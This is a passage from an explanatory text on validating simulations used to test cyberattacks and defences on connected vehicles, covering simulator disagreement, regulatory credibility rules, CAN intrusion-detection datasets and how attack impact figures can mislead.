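The developers ran the scenario ten times with the real app and ten times as a pure simulation, in which a simple program generated messages of the same size at about the same intervals. In the pure simulation, the median message took 2.9 milliseconds to arrive and 99.74% of messages got through. The distributions of delay and delivery with the real app were almost identical to those in the simulation.

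These delays cover only the time inside the simulated network. The developers separately timed the trip between the virtual machines and the simulator, which took a median of about 0.1 milliseconds in each direction and never more than 0.6. The two trips therefore typically add about 0.2 milliseconds to a message's delay, or 7% of the median. This is negligible for an app that reports positions every three seconds, but it would matter for any claim that depended on fractions of a millisecond.

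The study is a good example of a check tied to a particular use. The developers verified that emulation adds little distortion, but they did not validate the radio model, because both sets of runs used the same simulated radios. If the model of how hills block radio signals is wrong, both sets will contain the same error, and comparing them cannot reveal it. Someone would have to test real radios at the crater to find it.

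They also took these measurements under light traffic and without an attack, so the extra delay might be larger during an attack that floods the network. They warn that CyberVAN may be unsuitable for attacks that rely on particular hardware features or the exact timing of a processor's instructions. Researchers can attach real devices and run the scenario in real time for those attacks.

### The same test in two simulators

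When comparing a simulator with the physical system is too dangerous or expensive, researchers can repeat the test in a second simulator. If the results differ, at least one simulator is wrong, but matching results don't prove that either is right, since both may share the same mistaken assumption.

Borg and colleagues ran the same search for dangerous driving scenarios in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They kept the scene as simple as possible, with one car on a straight road, one pedestrian crossing from the right, and no buildings or shadows. The search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. It ran 40 times in each simulator and produced 400 scenarios for each.

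At first the simulators seemed to agree. The system missed the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios, or 57% and 59%. Then the team ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator:

- Of the 229 failures found in PreScan, only 78 (34%) recurred in Pro-SiVIC. In another 45 the situation was still dangerous but the system detected the pedestrian. In the remaining 106 the car and pedestrian no longer came dangerously close.
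- Of the 236 failures found in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) recurred in PreScan.

Some failures were likely to disappear when replayed in a second simulator, because the search selects scenarios that are extreme in the first, and those that barely qualify as dangerous there may fall below the threshold in the second. But this applies whichever simulator comes first, so it does not explain why so many more failures disappeared in one direction than in the other.

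The set-ups also had differences that the team could not fully remove. The standard pedestrian was a man in PreScan and a woman in Pro-SiVIC, and the two wore different clothes and ran differently. In Pro-SiVIC, about one message in five never reached the warning system because the receiving program was too slow. The team ran each scenario 20 times and used the most common result, and believes this solved the problem.

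In both simulators, the system failed to detect the pedestrian in every scenario with the car travelling at 72 kilometres an hour or more, but the two supported no other common conclusion about when it fails. An engineer who had used only one simulator would have drawn more conclusions and had no way to know which to discard.

Some measurements changed less between simulators than others. When Borg and colleagues reran the Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan, the pedestrian's closest distance to the warning zone in front of the car changed by a metre or less in 87% of cases, but the estimated time to collision changed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49%. The distance comes from the simulated movement of the car and pedestrian, while the time to collision comes from the simulated sensors, which differ more between products. The researchers advise testers to choose measures that depend as little as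 possible on a simulator's internal workings. The same advice would apply to choosing an impact metric for an attack.

Later studies have found similar problems with other simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) tested a lane-keeping system on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The system stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. Across three lane-keeping systems, only 47% of the failures found with a single simulator also occurred in others. Searching with two simulators together raised this to 70%. An earlier study, *Two is Better Than One* (2023), found that two general-purpose simulators together predicted failures better than either did alone, though it checked the predictions against a digital twin, which is itself a model.

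The newest evidence comes from *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), which ran 592 driving scenarios in both simple and detailed simulators. The simple simulators gave the driving software the true positions of everything around the car and used basic equations for the car's motion. The detailed ones used much fuller physics, and in some scenarios made the software work from simulated laser scans. The two kinds of simulator gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other.

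Those percentages make the agreement look better than it was, because most scenarios passed in both simulators. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. The paper's error rates imply that when either simulator reported a failure, the other also did only about 7% of the time for one system and 4% for the second. Two simulators that reported failures at random, at the same rates, would have agreed on about 78% and 67% of scenarios, so the actual agreement was no better than chance.

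The paper's text and figures conflict on whether the simple simulators mostly missed failures or mostly invented them. They certainly missed some, because when the team used the detailed simulator to rerun a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple one, 20% failed in an emergency-braking test and 16% in a motorway test. In a third test, where another car cuts in, six searches with the simple simulator tried about 3,700 scenarios and found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches with the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures each.

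Sorokin and colleagues treated the detailed simulator as ground truth but did not compare it with a real car. Their results show that the choice of simulator matters most when something goes wrong. This is a problem for attack experiments, which are designed to make something go wrong.

### What regulators require

Vehicle regulators have to decide when a manufacturer's simulation can count as evidence of safety. UN Regulation No 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that help steer, accelerate and brake while the driver stays responsible. One of its annexes describes a *credibility assessment* of whether a simulation is fit for its intended purpose. The assessment covers what the simulation can do, how accurate it is, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how well its users are trained, and whether it suits the system under test.

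The manufacturer states what the simulation is for, what the model assumes, and how large a difference from reality is acceptable. It then compares the simulation with real tests on measures such as vehicle speeds, detection rates and the moment when braking begins. It estimates how uncertainty in the inputs and the model affects the results, and adds a safety margin to allow for it. The assessment is more thorough if an error could have serious consequences or the simulation strongly influences the final product.

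An independent assessor audits the documents and may test the complete simulation. If the simulation's results do not match the physical tests well enough, the assessor can ask the manufacturer to repeat the simulated or physical tests and explain the difference.

This process is demanding on paper, but UNECE phrases most of it as recommendations. Manufacturers propose their own thresholds, and UNECE advises assessors not to replace the manufacturer's judgement of its staff's expertise with their own. Its strictness in practice will depend a good deal on the assessor. Leaving the thresholds open is still sensible, because no single error limit would suit both a parking assistant and a motorway system.

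In June 2026 a UNECE forum approved a framework for fully automated vehicles under which virtual test tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must combine simulation with track tests and trials on real roads. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft framework as built around a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

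The regulation for approving such vehicles is not yet in force. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

### Validating without causing the crash

The best way to validate a simulation of a motorway pile-up would be to cause a real one and compare the two, but the simulation exists because nobody can do that. A sceptic could therefore argue that every such simulation is unproven until someone does the real experiment, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

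Most claims are narrow enough for engineers to test parts of them safely, although no safe test could confirm an exact number of deaths from an attack on a whole city's traffic. For example, to test whether a warning delayed by two seconds makes a car hit a stationary vehicle around a bend, engineers can measure the car's stopping distance on a closed track, the message delay in a laboratory, and drivers' reaction times in a driving simulator. UNECE accepts this approach, and lets manufacturers validate models of the sensors, the vehicle and its surroundings separately or together.

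Models that are accurate when tested separately can still be wrong in combination. Safe tests also mostly cover ordinary conditions, while an attacker deliberately creates unusual ones. For example, drivers who have just received three false warnings may ignore the fourth, and data on normal driving would not reveal this. UNECE wants manufacturers to choose validation scenarios that justify confidence in the scenarios they leave out, which is much harder when an attacker chooses which scenarios occur.

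Engineers can also make a claim that allows for the remaining error. Suppose the simulated car stops in 60 metres if the warning arrives on time. At 25 metres per second, a two-second delay adds 50 metres, for a total of 110. Track tests show that the simulation's stopping distances may be wrong by up to 10% in either direction, so the true distance with a prompt warning is between 54 and 66 metres. This error doesn't affect the 50 metres added by the delay, so the true distance with a late warning is between 104 and 116 metres.

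If the stationary vehicle is 80 metres away, the car stops in time with a prompt warning and crashes with a late one, even allowing for the margin of error. If the vehicle is 105 metres away, the simulation predicts a crash when the warning is late, but the real car might stop a metre short of the vehicle. To settle that case, the engineers would need a more accurate braking model, which they could get from further track tests without crashing a car.

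## Testing attacks and defences on vehicle networks

Track tests can measure a car's stopping distance and show whether an attack that works on a controller outside a car still works on a moving car. The best-known study of that question started with tests on a workbench and finished with tests on a runway.

### From the bench to the runway

Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues at the University of Washington and UC San Diego published *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* in 2010. They bought two cars of the same model to check that their results were not specific to one vehicle. They assumed that the attacker could already send messages on the car's internal network.

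The researchers first took controllers out of a car and studied them one at a time on a bench. They then tested the whole car while it was stationary, raising it on jack stands when the wheels had to turn. Finally, they repeated some of the tests on the runway of a disused airport, with a driver in the car and the rest of the team in a second car alongside.

A controller tested alone on a bench receives no messages from the rest of the car, so it may behave as if something is broken. When the whole car is on jack stands, all its controllers are connected, but the car has no momentum and its tyres carry no weight.

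Most of the effects the team retested on the runway, such as stopping the engine, matched those on the jack stands, but the brakes behaved differently. On the stands, the brake controller had accepted certain commands without authentication, even with the wheels turning at 40 miles an hour. On the runway, it required authentication once the car was moving faster than about 5 miles an hour. This may be because the controller did not register the car as moving on the stands, where only the driven wheels turn. The team thought this safeguard would be only a minor obstacle to an attacker, but they would have missed it if they had tested only on the stands.

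The team could see the brakes release when the car was on stands, but the runway test also showed the effect on a driver, who pressed the pedal as hard as possible and could not slow the car.

A controller's response to a message can depend on the vehicle's state, such as its speed or whether the engine is running, so a test on a parked car will miss a safeguard that works only above walking pace. A simulation can have the opposite problem. The standard for the car's internal messages called for controllers to refuse certain maintenance commands while the car was moving, but the team found that some controllers obeyed them anyway. A simulation written from the standard would have included a safeguard that the real car lacked.

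These experiments showed that the attacks were possible on that model of car for someone already connected to its network, but not how likely such attacks were. In a statement published by UC San Diego, the researchers advised owners not to be "overly concerned", because they knew of nobody targeting cars and the attacks took considerable skill to develop.

Critics objected that an attacker with physical access to a car could sabotage it without a computer. In 2011 Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, from the same two universities, conceded in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* that critics had "justifiably" seen the assumption of prior physical access as unrealistic. They showed that attackers could also get in remotely, including over Bluetooth and the cellular network. This made the earlier runway results matter to many more people, although it did not make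 them more accurate.

### Nine cars in a simulated platoon

A platoon is a convoy of cars that drive close together and coordinate their speeds by radio. Testing attacks on a real platoon would endanger several drivers at once. In *Severity of Attacks in a Vehicle Platoon by Model-Based Simulation*, Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues simulated nine cars with a target gap of 10 metres.

A central controller receives each car's position, speed and acceleration over a simulated 5G network and sends back the acceleration each follower should apply. The round trip takes 66 milliseconds on average. The team packaged the cars and the controller as separate FMI models and ran them together. Each run lasted three simulated minutes, with the attack starting after one minute.

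The attacker targets one car. In an actuator attack, the attacker changes the acceleration command that the car carries out. In a sensor attack, the attacker falsifies the car's reported position, speed and acceleration in a way that keeps them consistent with one another. The team sorted 2,016 runs by the smallest gap between any two cars:

| Attack | Runs | Always above 8 m | 8 m or less, no collision | Collision |
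|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Leader's sensors | 576 | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| First follower's sensors | 288 | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| Fourth follower's sensors | 288 | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| First follower's actuators | 384 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Fourth follower's actuators | 384 | 75% | 25% | 0% |

The baseline runs, which had no attack, cover 96 driving patterns of the lead car and contain no collisions, so the attacks must have caused the collisions in the other rows.

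The percentages are harder to interpret. All three sensor attacks caused collisions in exactly two-thirds of runs, and none left cars too close together without a collision. The team used three variants of the sensor attack, so probably two variants always caused a collision and the third never did. If so, the two-thirds figure depends on which variants the team chose. Adding another harmless variant would have lowered the collision rate to half.

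The results in the "8 m or less" column depend heavily on the threshold the team chose. In one plotted run, the actuator attack narrows the gap from 10 metres to almost exactly 8. A slightly lower threshold would have moved that run into the safe column.

The table may also understate how severe actuator attacks are. All these runs used one small alteration, which the team chose because it would be hard to notice. In a separate series of runs, larger alterations made the first follower hit the leader.

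That series also provides a check on the software. In the controller's formula, each metre of error in the gap changes the requested acceleration by 0.04 metres per second squared. A constant false acceleration should therefore produce a steady gap error of 25 metres (1 ÷ 0.04) for each metre per second squared, and the simulation gave 25.4. This is good evidence that the software implements the formula correctly, but it doesn't show that the simulation matches real vehicles.

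Bernardeschi and colleagues call their models "high-fidelity" but do not compare them with real vehicles. They plan to validate the results with more detailed simulators, but that would still not test them against physical vehicles. The simulated cars follow every command from the central controller, whereas many real cars have automatic emergency braking that relies on their own radar or cameras. This omission seems especially important because such braking might prevent some of these collisions, although it might react too late at a distance of 10 metres.

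The researchers also inserted the attacks directly into the car models, so they did not test whether anyone could gain that kind of access to a real platoon. They conclude only that some platoons would crash if an attacker could falsify these signals and the cars had no other protection. This can still help a designer decide which signals to protect first.

### From a false message to a moving car

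The Pisa attacks act directly on a car's signals. An attacker who sends false radio messages has less control, because the message has to arrive, the receiving car's software has to accept it as true, and the car has to act on it. Many studies examine only whether the message arrives.

In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) built a simulation that records each message, the receiving car's decision and the car's subsequent movement. It includes 76 configurable attacks in nine groups, such as false positions, replayed messages and cars that do not exist. They ran it on a traffic scenario with 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 were attackers and 150 could react to the messages they received.

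Every group of attacks led to speed changes that the team could trace to false messages. In one sequence, a car reacted to a false message and then truthfully reported its new movement, and that report affected a second car. Anyone looking only for false messages would have missed the effect on the second car.

The team switched off message security for these runs. For the 150 reacting cars, they also disabled the traffic simulator's check for a safe following speed whenever a message-based command was active. Both choices make the chain easier to observe, since the simulator would otherwise override many dangerous commands, but they also make the simulated cars easier to crash than real ones.

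### What a signature costs

One defence against false messages is a digital signature, which lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. Powerful quantum computers could break the signature schemes in common use, so engineers are testing *post-quantum* schemes designed to resist them. These tend to produce larger signatures, which could make a collision warning arrive too late to be useful.

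*End-to-End Co-Simulation Testbed* (Ahmad, Abrar and colleagues, 2025) tested one such scheme, Falcon-512, with OpenCAMS, which joins CARLA, SUMO and OMNeT++. In the simulation, eight cars approached a junction with traffic lights, and a roadside unit with radar and a laser scanner estimated when each car would reach the middle. If two cars were due there within two seconds of each other, the unit signed and broadcast a warning.

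Signing a warning took 0.30 milliseconds on average and verifying it took 0.11. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers about a centimetre in the combined time, so the computation adds no significant delay, although a car's processor may be slower than the computer in the experiment. These figures also leave out the time taken to send the message by radio. Ahmad and colleagues do not report the total delay from detecting the danger to warning the driver, which determines whether the driver can stop in time.

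The radio channel was busy only 2% of the time, and each car received 57 of the 61 warnings, or 93%. The researchers treat this as evidence that the signatures did not cause congestion. It probably is for eight cars at one junction, but the channel was nearly empty, and larger signatures are most likely to cause trouble on a crowded one.

It is also odd that all eight cars missed exactly four warnings. If each car had lost messages independently at that rate, the chance of this would be about three in a million. Something probably affected all the cars together, perhaps at the start or end of the run. Testing an attack or a defence requires a baseline run without it, but Ahmad and colleagues report no run with conventional signatures or with none, so their results cannot show whether the post-quantum signatures contributed to the missed warnings.

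The case study used a traffic simulation to test whether the defence is fast enough to use. It included no attacker, but a traffic simulation could add little to the evidence that nobody can forge a signature, which comes from mathematics and years of failed attempts to break the scheme.

A valid signature does not prove that a message is true, however. An attacker who controls a legitimate car can sign a false position, and a roadside unit with a faulty sensor will sign a false warning. Receivers therefore also need to judge whether a message is plausible.

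### Scoring a lie detector for cars

*Misbehaviour detection* is the task of spotting false information in correctly signed messages. Researchers used to test each detector on their own simulations, which they often did not publish, so detectors were nearly impossible to compare. *VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) introduced a public dataset to make comparison possible.

The dataset contains every message that each car received in simulations of Luxembourg traffic, run with SUMO and OMNeT++. It has 225 runs of 100 seconds, covering five ways of falsifying a position, three traffic densities and three proportions of attackers, with five repetitions of each combination. A separate file records the true positions and identifies the attackers, so anyone can run a detector on the messages and check its results.

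The simplest score is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, but it is misleading when attacks are rare. If 1% of messages are false, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. Van der Heijden and colleagues recommend two other measures:

- *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct.
- *Recall* is the share of false messages that the detector catches.

Even precision depends on how common attacks are in the data. Suppose a detector catches 90% of false messages and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If 3,000 of 10,000 messages are false, it raises 2,700 correct alarms and 350 wrong ones, a precision of 89%. If only 100 are false, the same detector raises 90 correct alarms and 495 wrong ones, a precision of 15%.

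Attackers make up about 10, 20 or 30% of the cars in VeReMi. Such high shares make it easier to collect examples, but a detector's precision on this dataset is a poor guide to its precision on a road where nearly everyone is honest. In the dataset's densest traffic, a car receives about ten messages a second, so a detector that wrongly flags even 1% of them would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds.

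Van der Heijden and colleagues used the data to compare four simple detectors, and none worked against every attack. One detector's precision against one attack stayed at 0.3 whatever its settings, which was no better than random because the proportion of attackers was also 0.3. The random positions were among the easiest attacks to catch, but they looked more like the output of a broken satellite receiver than a deliberate deception.

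A 2020 extension of VeReMi added realistic sensor errors. Without them, honest cars always report their positions perfectly, which makes false reports too easy to spot. The newest version, VeReMi NextGen, appeared in June 2026 with 15 types of attack, three driver profiles, and fixed training and test sets.

The original developers warned that they had designed the dataset for "*detection*, not for *response*", because its cars cannot react to what a detector decides. NextGen has the same limit. Gaber and colleagues explain that its developers insert the attacks into recorded messages after the simulation has finished. This makes new attacks easy to add, but the recorded traffic continues as if the false messages had never been sent. A detector could therefore score well on this data even if it would raise its alarm only after the car had braked.

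Researchers can also choose which attacks to include in their tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026), for example, uses three kinds of false position, one kind of false speed, and delayed messages. This selection is reasonable, but a real attacker could use other attacks.

### How a dataset can give the answer away

Attack detectors for a car's internal network have a similar problem. Their designers usually test them on recorded CAN traffic, some of which contains attacks. If the attack recordings differ from the normal ones in some irrelevant way, a detector can learn that difference and only appear to recognise attacks.

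Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026) point out in *CAN We Trust Your Results?* that the attacks in the widely used Car-Hacking dataset were recorded in a stationary car and the normal traffic in a moving one. An intrusion detector that only distinguishes parked cars from moving ones could therefore get an excellent score. On the road, it might miss an attack on a moving car and raise a false alarm whenever someone parked.

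Other datasets have different faults:

- In one early dataset, the documentation says that two of the attacks begin after about 250 seconds. *A Comprehensive Guide to CAN IDS Data & Introduction of the ROAD Dataset* (2020) reports that they run through the entire recording. Anyone who trusted the documentation would have taught a detector that some attack traffic was normal.
- The creators of another dataset simulated an attack that floods the network by overwriting ten seconds of recorded traffic. *can-train-and-test* (2023) notes that real floods are much noisier. The artificial one lacks the disruption a real flood would cause, so results on it may not carry over to a car.
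- Some common datasets contain only crude attacks that send messages at very high rates. According to *Benchmarking Frameworks and Comparative Studies of Controller Area Network (CAN) Intrusion Detection* (2024), trivial detectors that look only at timing can catch these, so a high score says little about subtler attacks.

The same review notes that nobody can verify the physical effect of an attack that exists only in an edited recording. The altered messages might have disabled a real car, or the car might have ignored them. The ROAD dataset avoids this problem for many of its attacks, which were carried out on a real car. *Time-Based CAN Intrusion Detection Benchmark* (Blevins, Moriano and colleagues, 2021) calls it the first open dataset of its kind to include real, stealthy attacks with physically verified effects. The car was on a dynamometer, whose rollers let the wheels turn while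 the car stays in place, so the conditions were closer to Koscher's tests on jack stands than to the runway tests.

Koltai and colleagues tested how much the choice of data matters by running five detectors on seven datasets, although not every detector could read every dataset. They used the F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. Each detector did well on the data its designers had used, but often much worse on other data. One that learns the usual order of messages scored 99.9% on its designers' dataset, but between 23% and 44% on the two cars and laboratory network in another dataset.

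Under identical attacks, a detector that learns which signals normally occur together scored 89% on a Renault Clio but 30% on an Opel Astra, which was no better than guessing. Since the attacks were the same, the difference probably came from the cars' normal traffic. A manufacturer that tested only the Renault would not have discovered that the detector failed on the Opel.

F1 scores can also mislead. A third detector had an F1 score of 98% on one dataset, but its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates on attacks and on normal traffic, was 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The published scores imply that about 98% of the items in that test contained an attack, so a detector that flagged everything would have had an F1 score of 99%.

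Human error can also distort results. Koltai and colleagues had meant to include a sixth detector, which Olufowobi and colleagues published in 2020, but found that its results appeared to swap correctly identified attacks with correctly identified normal messages, making it look better than it was. Its developers confirmed the inconsistency, but other researchers had already cited the paper widely.

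The comparison has weaknesses too. Koltai and colleagues mostly left the detectors at their default settings, so careful tuning might have improved some results. But where a detector produced a score instead of a yes-or-no answer, they used the alarm threshold that gave the best F1, which an engineer could not find for a new car without already knowing which messages were attacks. These choices affect the exact scores, but they are unlikely to explain a drop from 89% to 30%.

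### Why defences need more evidence

As with the Jeep, one success on the runway was enough to prove that an attack was possible. The claim that a detector protects the car covers every attack someone might try, including ones the detector's designers never thought of, so a single counterexample can refute it.

Running more tests helps less than one might expect, because attackers do not pick their attacks at random. Suppose a detector catches 300 attacks out of 300. If future attacks were a random sample from the same source, its designers could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of them. But attackers look for attacks that the detector misses, and if they find one they can use it every time.

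Koltai and colleagues broke down the scores of three detectors by type of attack. The best of the three scored 94% against floods of high-priority messages, 51% against replayed messages and only 14% against attacks that silence a controller. These results suggest that an attacker trying to avoid detection would favour silencing a controller, so an average over the attack types would overstate the detector's performance against that attacker.

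A fairer test would let someone else choose the attacks after the designers have finished, and tell that person how the detector works. Koltai and colleagues say research has paid little attention to attackers who adapt in this way. The test should also include cars the designers did not use, and long periods of ordinary driving to count false alarms. To test whether the defence prevents crashes, the simulated car has to be able to react.

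Designers can also make a narrower claim, as they do for signature schemes. A signature scheme's security argument covers every possible forgery without listing them, provided that the underlying mathematical problem is hard and the attacker does not have the key. It can do this because it does not cover whether the message is true. Judging the content, as a plausibility detector does, is harder, so the detector's designers can rarely offer more than a list of attacks it has caught and the conditions in which it caught them.

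General claims about attacks need the same broad evidence. The Pisa team tested one controller with one group of settings, which is not enough to show that sensor attacks make platoons crash in general.

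## When simulated impact figures mislead

An **impact metric** measures an attack's effect, such as added delay, the number of collisions or the share of runs that reach a harmful state. People who repeat these figures tend to leave out the assumptions behind them, such as the lack of automatic emergency braking in the Pisa platoon simulations. Even an accurate figure can mislead readers who take it to mean something the experiment did not measure.

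### Four links between a message and a crash

A false message does harm only if a car accepts it, a controller changes its output in response, and the resulting change in the car's movement disrupts traffic or reduces safety.

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 false warnings. Cars accept 800 of them, 400 change a controller's output, 100 make a car brake noticeably, and 5 lead to a collision. An experimenter could truthfully report a success rate of 80%, 40%, 10% or 0.5%, depending on which of these outcomes counted as success. A reader who sees "80% success" in a paper about road safety will probably assume that 80% of the warnings caused crashes.

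A high figure from early in the chain therefore often overstates the harm. But it can also understate the harm when one accepted message disturbs several vehicles, as happened in the simulation by Gaber and colleagues.

### One attack, two percentages

Suppose an attack on traffic lights adds 50 seconds to every trip through a junction. At a quiet junction where drivers normally lose 10 seconds, the delay rises to 60 seconds, six times as long. At a busy one where they normally lose 80 seconds, it rises to 130, about 1.6 times as long. Reporting the delay as a multiple makes the attack on the quiet junction sound far worse, even though drivers lose the same extra 50 seconds at both.

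A study of traffic signals shows how much an impact figure can depend on the choice of baseline. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues simulated attacks on I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that times traffic lights using the positions and speeds that connected cars report. Earlier tests had found that I-SIG cut total delay by 26.6%. False reports from a single car raised total delay by as much as 68.1% compared with I-SIG working normally, but by 23.4% compared with having no I-SIG at all.

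Both figures can be right. If drivers lose 100 seconds with the old lights, they lose 73.4 with I-SIG and 123.4 with I-SIG under attack. Engineers in a city that already uses I-SIG need the 68% figure, while those deciding whether to install it need the 23% figure. The 23% figure is less certain because it comes from applying the simulated 68.1% rise to the delay that remained after the 26.6% reduction in the earlier experiment. That calculation is valid only if the two experiments had similar traffic.

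Delay also differs from travel time. Chen and colleagues define delay as the extra time a trip takes compared with driving at the speed limit without stopping. In one set of runs, delay rose by 46.2%, which they illustrate as a one-hour trip taking nearly an hour and a half. That would be true only if the whole hour had been delay. If 15 of the 60 minutes were delay, the attack would add about 7 minutes.

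An attack's success rate should also be compared with how often the system fails without the attack. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested attacks that change a stop sign's appearance so that a camera-based detector misses it. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2%, the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign, averaged over nine distance ranges between 4 and 45 metres. But the detector, the older YOLO v2, never detected even an ordinary stop sign from more than 20 metres away. The published detection rates imply that it missed the ordinary sign 66.4% of the time by the same measure, so the attack added less than five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

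Simulated cars stray a little from their intended path even when nobody attacks them, so *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on AI models that drive cars, counts only the extra deviation under attack.

### Fooling a detector and fooling a car

An attack's per-frame success rate against a car's detector cannot by itself predict how often the car will run a stop sign, because the rest of the car may compensate for the detector's mistakes. Suppose an attack makes the detector miss a stop sign in 90% of frames. The car has 30 frames in which to detect the sign, and it will stop if it detects the sign in any of them. If the misses are independent, the detector misses the sign in all 30 frames in only about 4% of approaches (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). If the misses are fully correlated, perhaps because the light on a given day determines whether the attack works, it misses the sign in all 30 frames in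 90% of approaches.

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks on sign detectors would make a whole driving system run a stop sign. They filmed altered signs beside a real road and measured each detector's detection rate at each distance. They then applied these rates to a simulated car with object-tracking, planning and control software, and ran it ten times at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 miles an hour. None of the attacks made the car run the sign in any condition where it would normally have stopped.

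The attacks failed because most of the detector's misses came before the car had to start braking. At 30 miles an hour, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one attack, the detector still recognised the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres from it, so the car could stop in time.

The team then redesigned the attacks to account for how the car tracks objects and brakes. The table gives results for three detectors, each at the highest tested speed at which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign.

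| Detector | Speed | Attack | Frames in which the detector missed the sign | Runs in which the car ran the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | Original | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | Redesigned | 87.8% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | Original | 53.3% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | Redesigned | 70.4% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | Original | 41.0% | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | Redesigned | 62.3% | 100% |

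One detector had a miss rate of 71.2% and no violations, while another had a lower miss rate, 62.3%, and a violation in every run. The redesigned attacks were less reliable at lower speeds. At 25 miles an hour, the attack on YOLO v3 worked in 40% of runs, and the attack on YOLO v5 worked in 10%, and only after a further adjustment.

The zeros are uncertain, because an attack that works one time in ten would still fail in all ten runs about 35% of the time. The simulation also dropped detections at random in each frame, as in the independent case above. Real misses probably come in streaks, because consecutive frames look alike, and a long streak makes tracking software stop tracking a sign. When Wang and colleagues varied the tracking and braking settings for YOLO v5 at 35 miles an hour, the original attack's violation rate ranged from 0% to 50%.

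Some of the same group later tested production cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, testing 30 combinations of attack, sign and car three times each. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and failed every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%. In the original papers, the average was 51.6% against detectors the attacks were not designed for.

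The published figures were far too high for most of these cars, but too low for one. An attack fooled that car in all three runs, though its original paper reported a success rate of only 18.9%.

The low overall rate may be due to the cars' memory. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after detecting it for one second, and cleared it only after driving past. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work during the whole approach, while an attack that fakes one has to work only once. Suppose an attack works in every frame during half of the approach and in none during the other half. Its success rate per frame is 50%, but it would never hide a real sign and would always make a fake one appear.

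This explanation is sound in principle but fits the test results poorly. The one car without such a memory resisted every attack, while the car that failed had one. The experiment also measured only whether the right sign appeared on the car's display, at 5 miles an hour in an empty rooftop car park. It did not show how a driver, or a car that obeys signs automatically, would have responded.

Component tests can also make a system look safer than it is. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tested neural networks that steer a car, first on sets of images and then in a simulator where each steering decision affected what the network saw next. Whenever the two tests disagreed, the image test gave the more favourable result. Errors that looked acceptable on single images added up until the car left its lane. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace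 Their Online Testing?* (2021) also found that image tests missed many of the safety violations that appeared when the network was driving. Neither study involved an attacker, but image tests could also miss an attack that caused a small steering error in every frame.

### Responses that a simulation leaves out

A car's other software may overrule a component that an attacker has fooled. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) used the CARLA simulator to test printed patterns that mislead a car's camera against three complete, unmodified driving programs from a public competition. Patterns designed to make the car stop worked against all three.

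Patterns designed to steer the car out of its lane were much less effective. They fooled the neural networks in two of the programs into predicting the wrong direction, but the cars still drove normally. Both programs compare the network's prediction with the planned route and can fall back on GPS if the two differ too much. When the team switched off these rules in one program, the attack succeeded. In the other it still failed, probably because of the software that turns a predicted path into steering commands. In a test of the neural networks alone, all of these attacks would have counted as successes.

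Wong and colleagues calculated that the GPS rules made steering attacks on one program impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. The rules did not help against the stopping attacks, presumably because a stationary car is still on its route. Simulated daylight bleached the patterns, so the team turned off its effect on them, which made the stopping attacks somewhat easier.

Traffic signals have fallback controls as well. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) studied I-SIG again, with an attacker who did not know how it worked and had to learn by observing it. A hardware monitor in the signal cabinet limits how long each light can stay green and prevents conflicting green lights, whatever data the system receives. The attacker could therefore cause delay but could not, for example, send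 two streams of traffic into each other.

Total delay rose by 19% under one attack and 23% under another, compared with a run with the same traffic and no attack. Huang and colleagues say that earlier studies, in which the attacker knew the control logic or had full access, give an upper bound on the impact.

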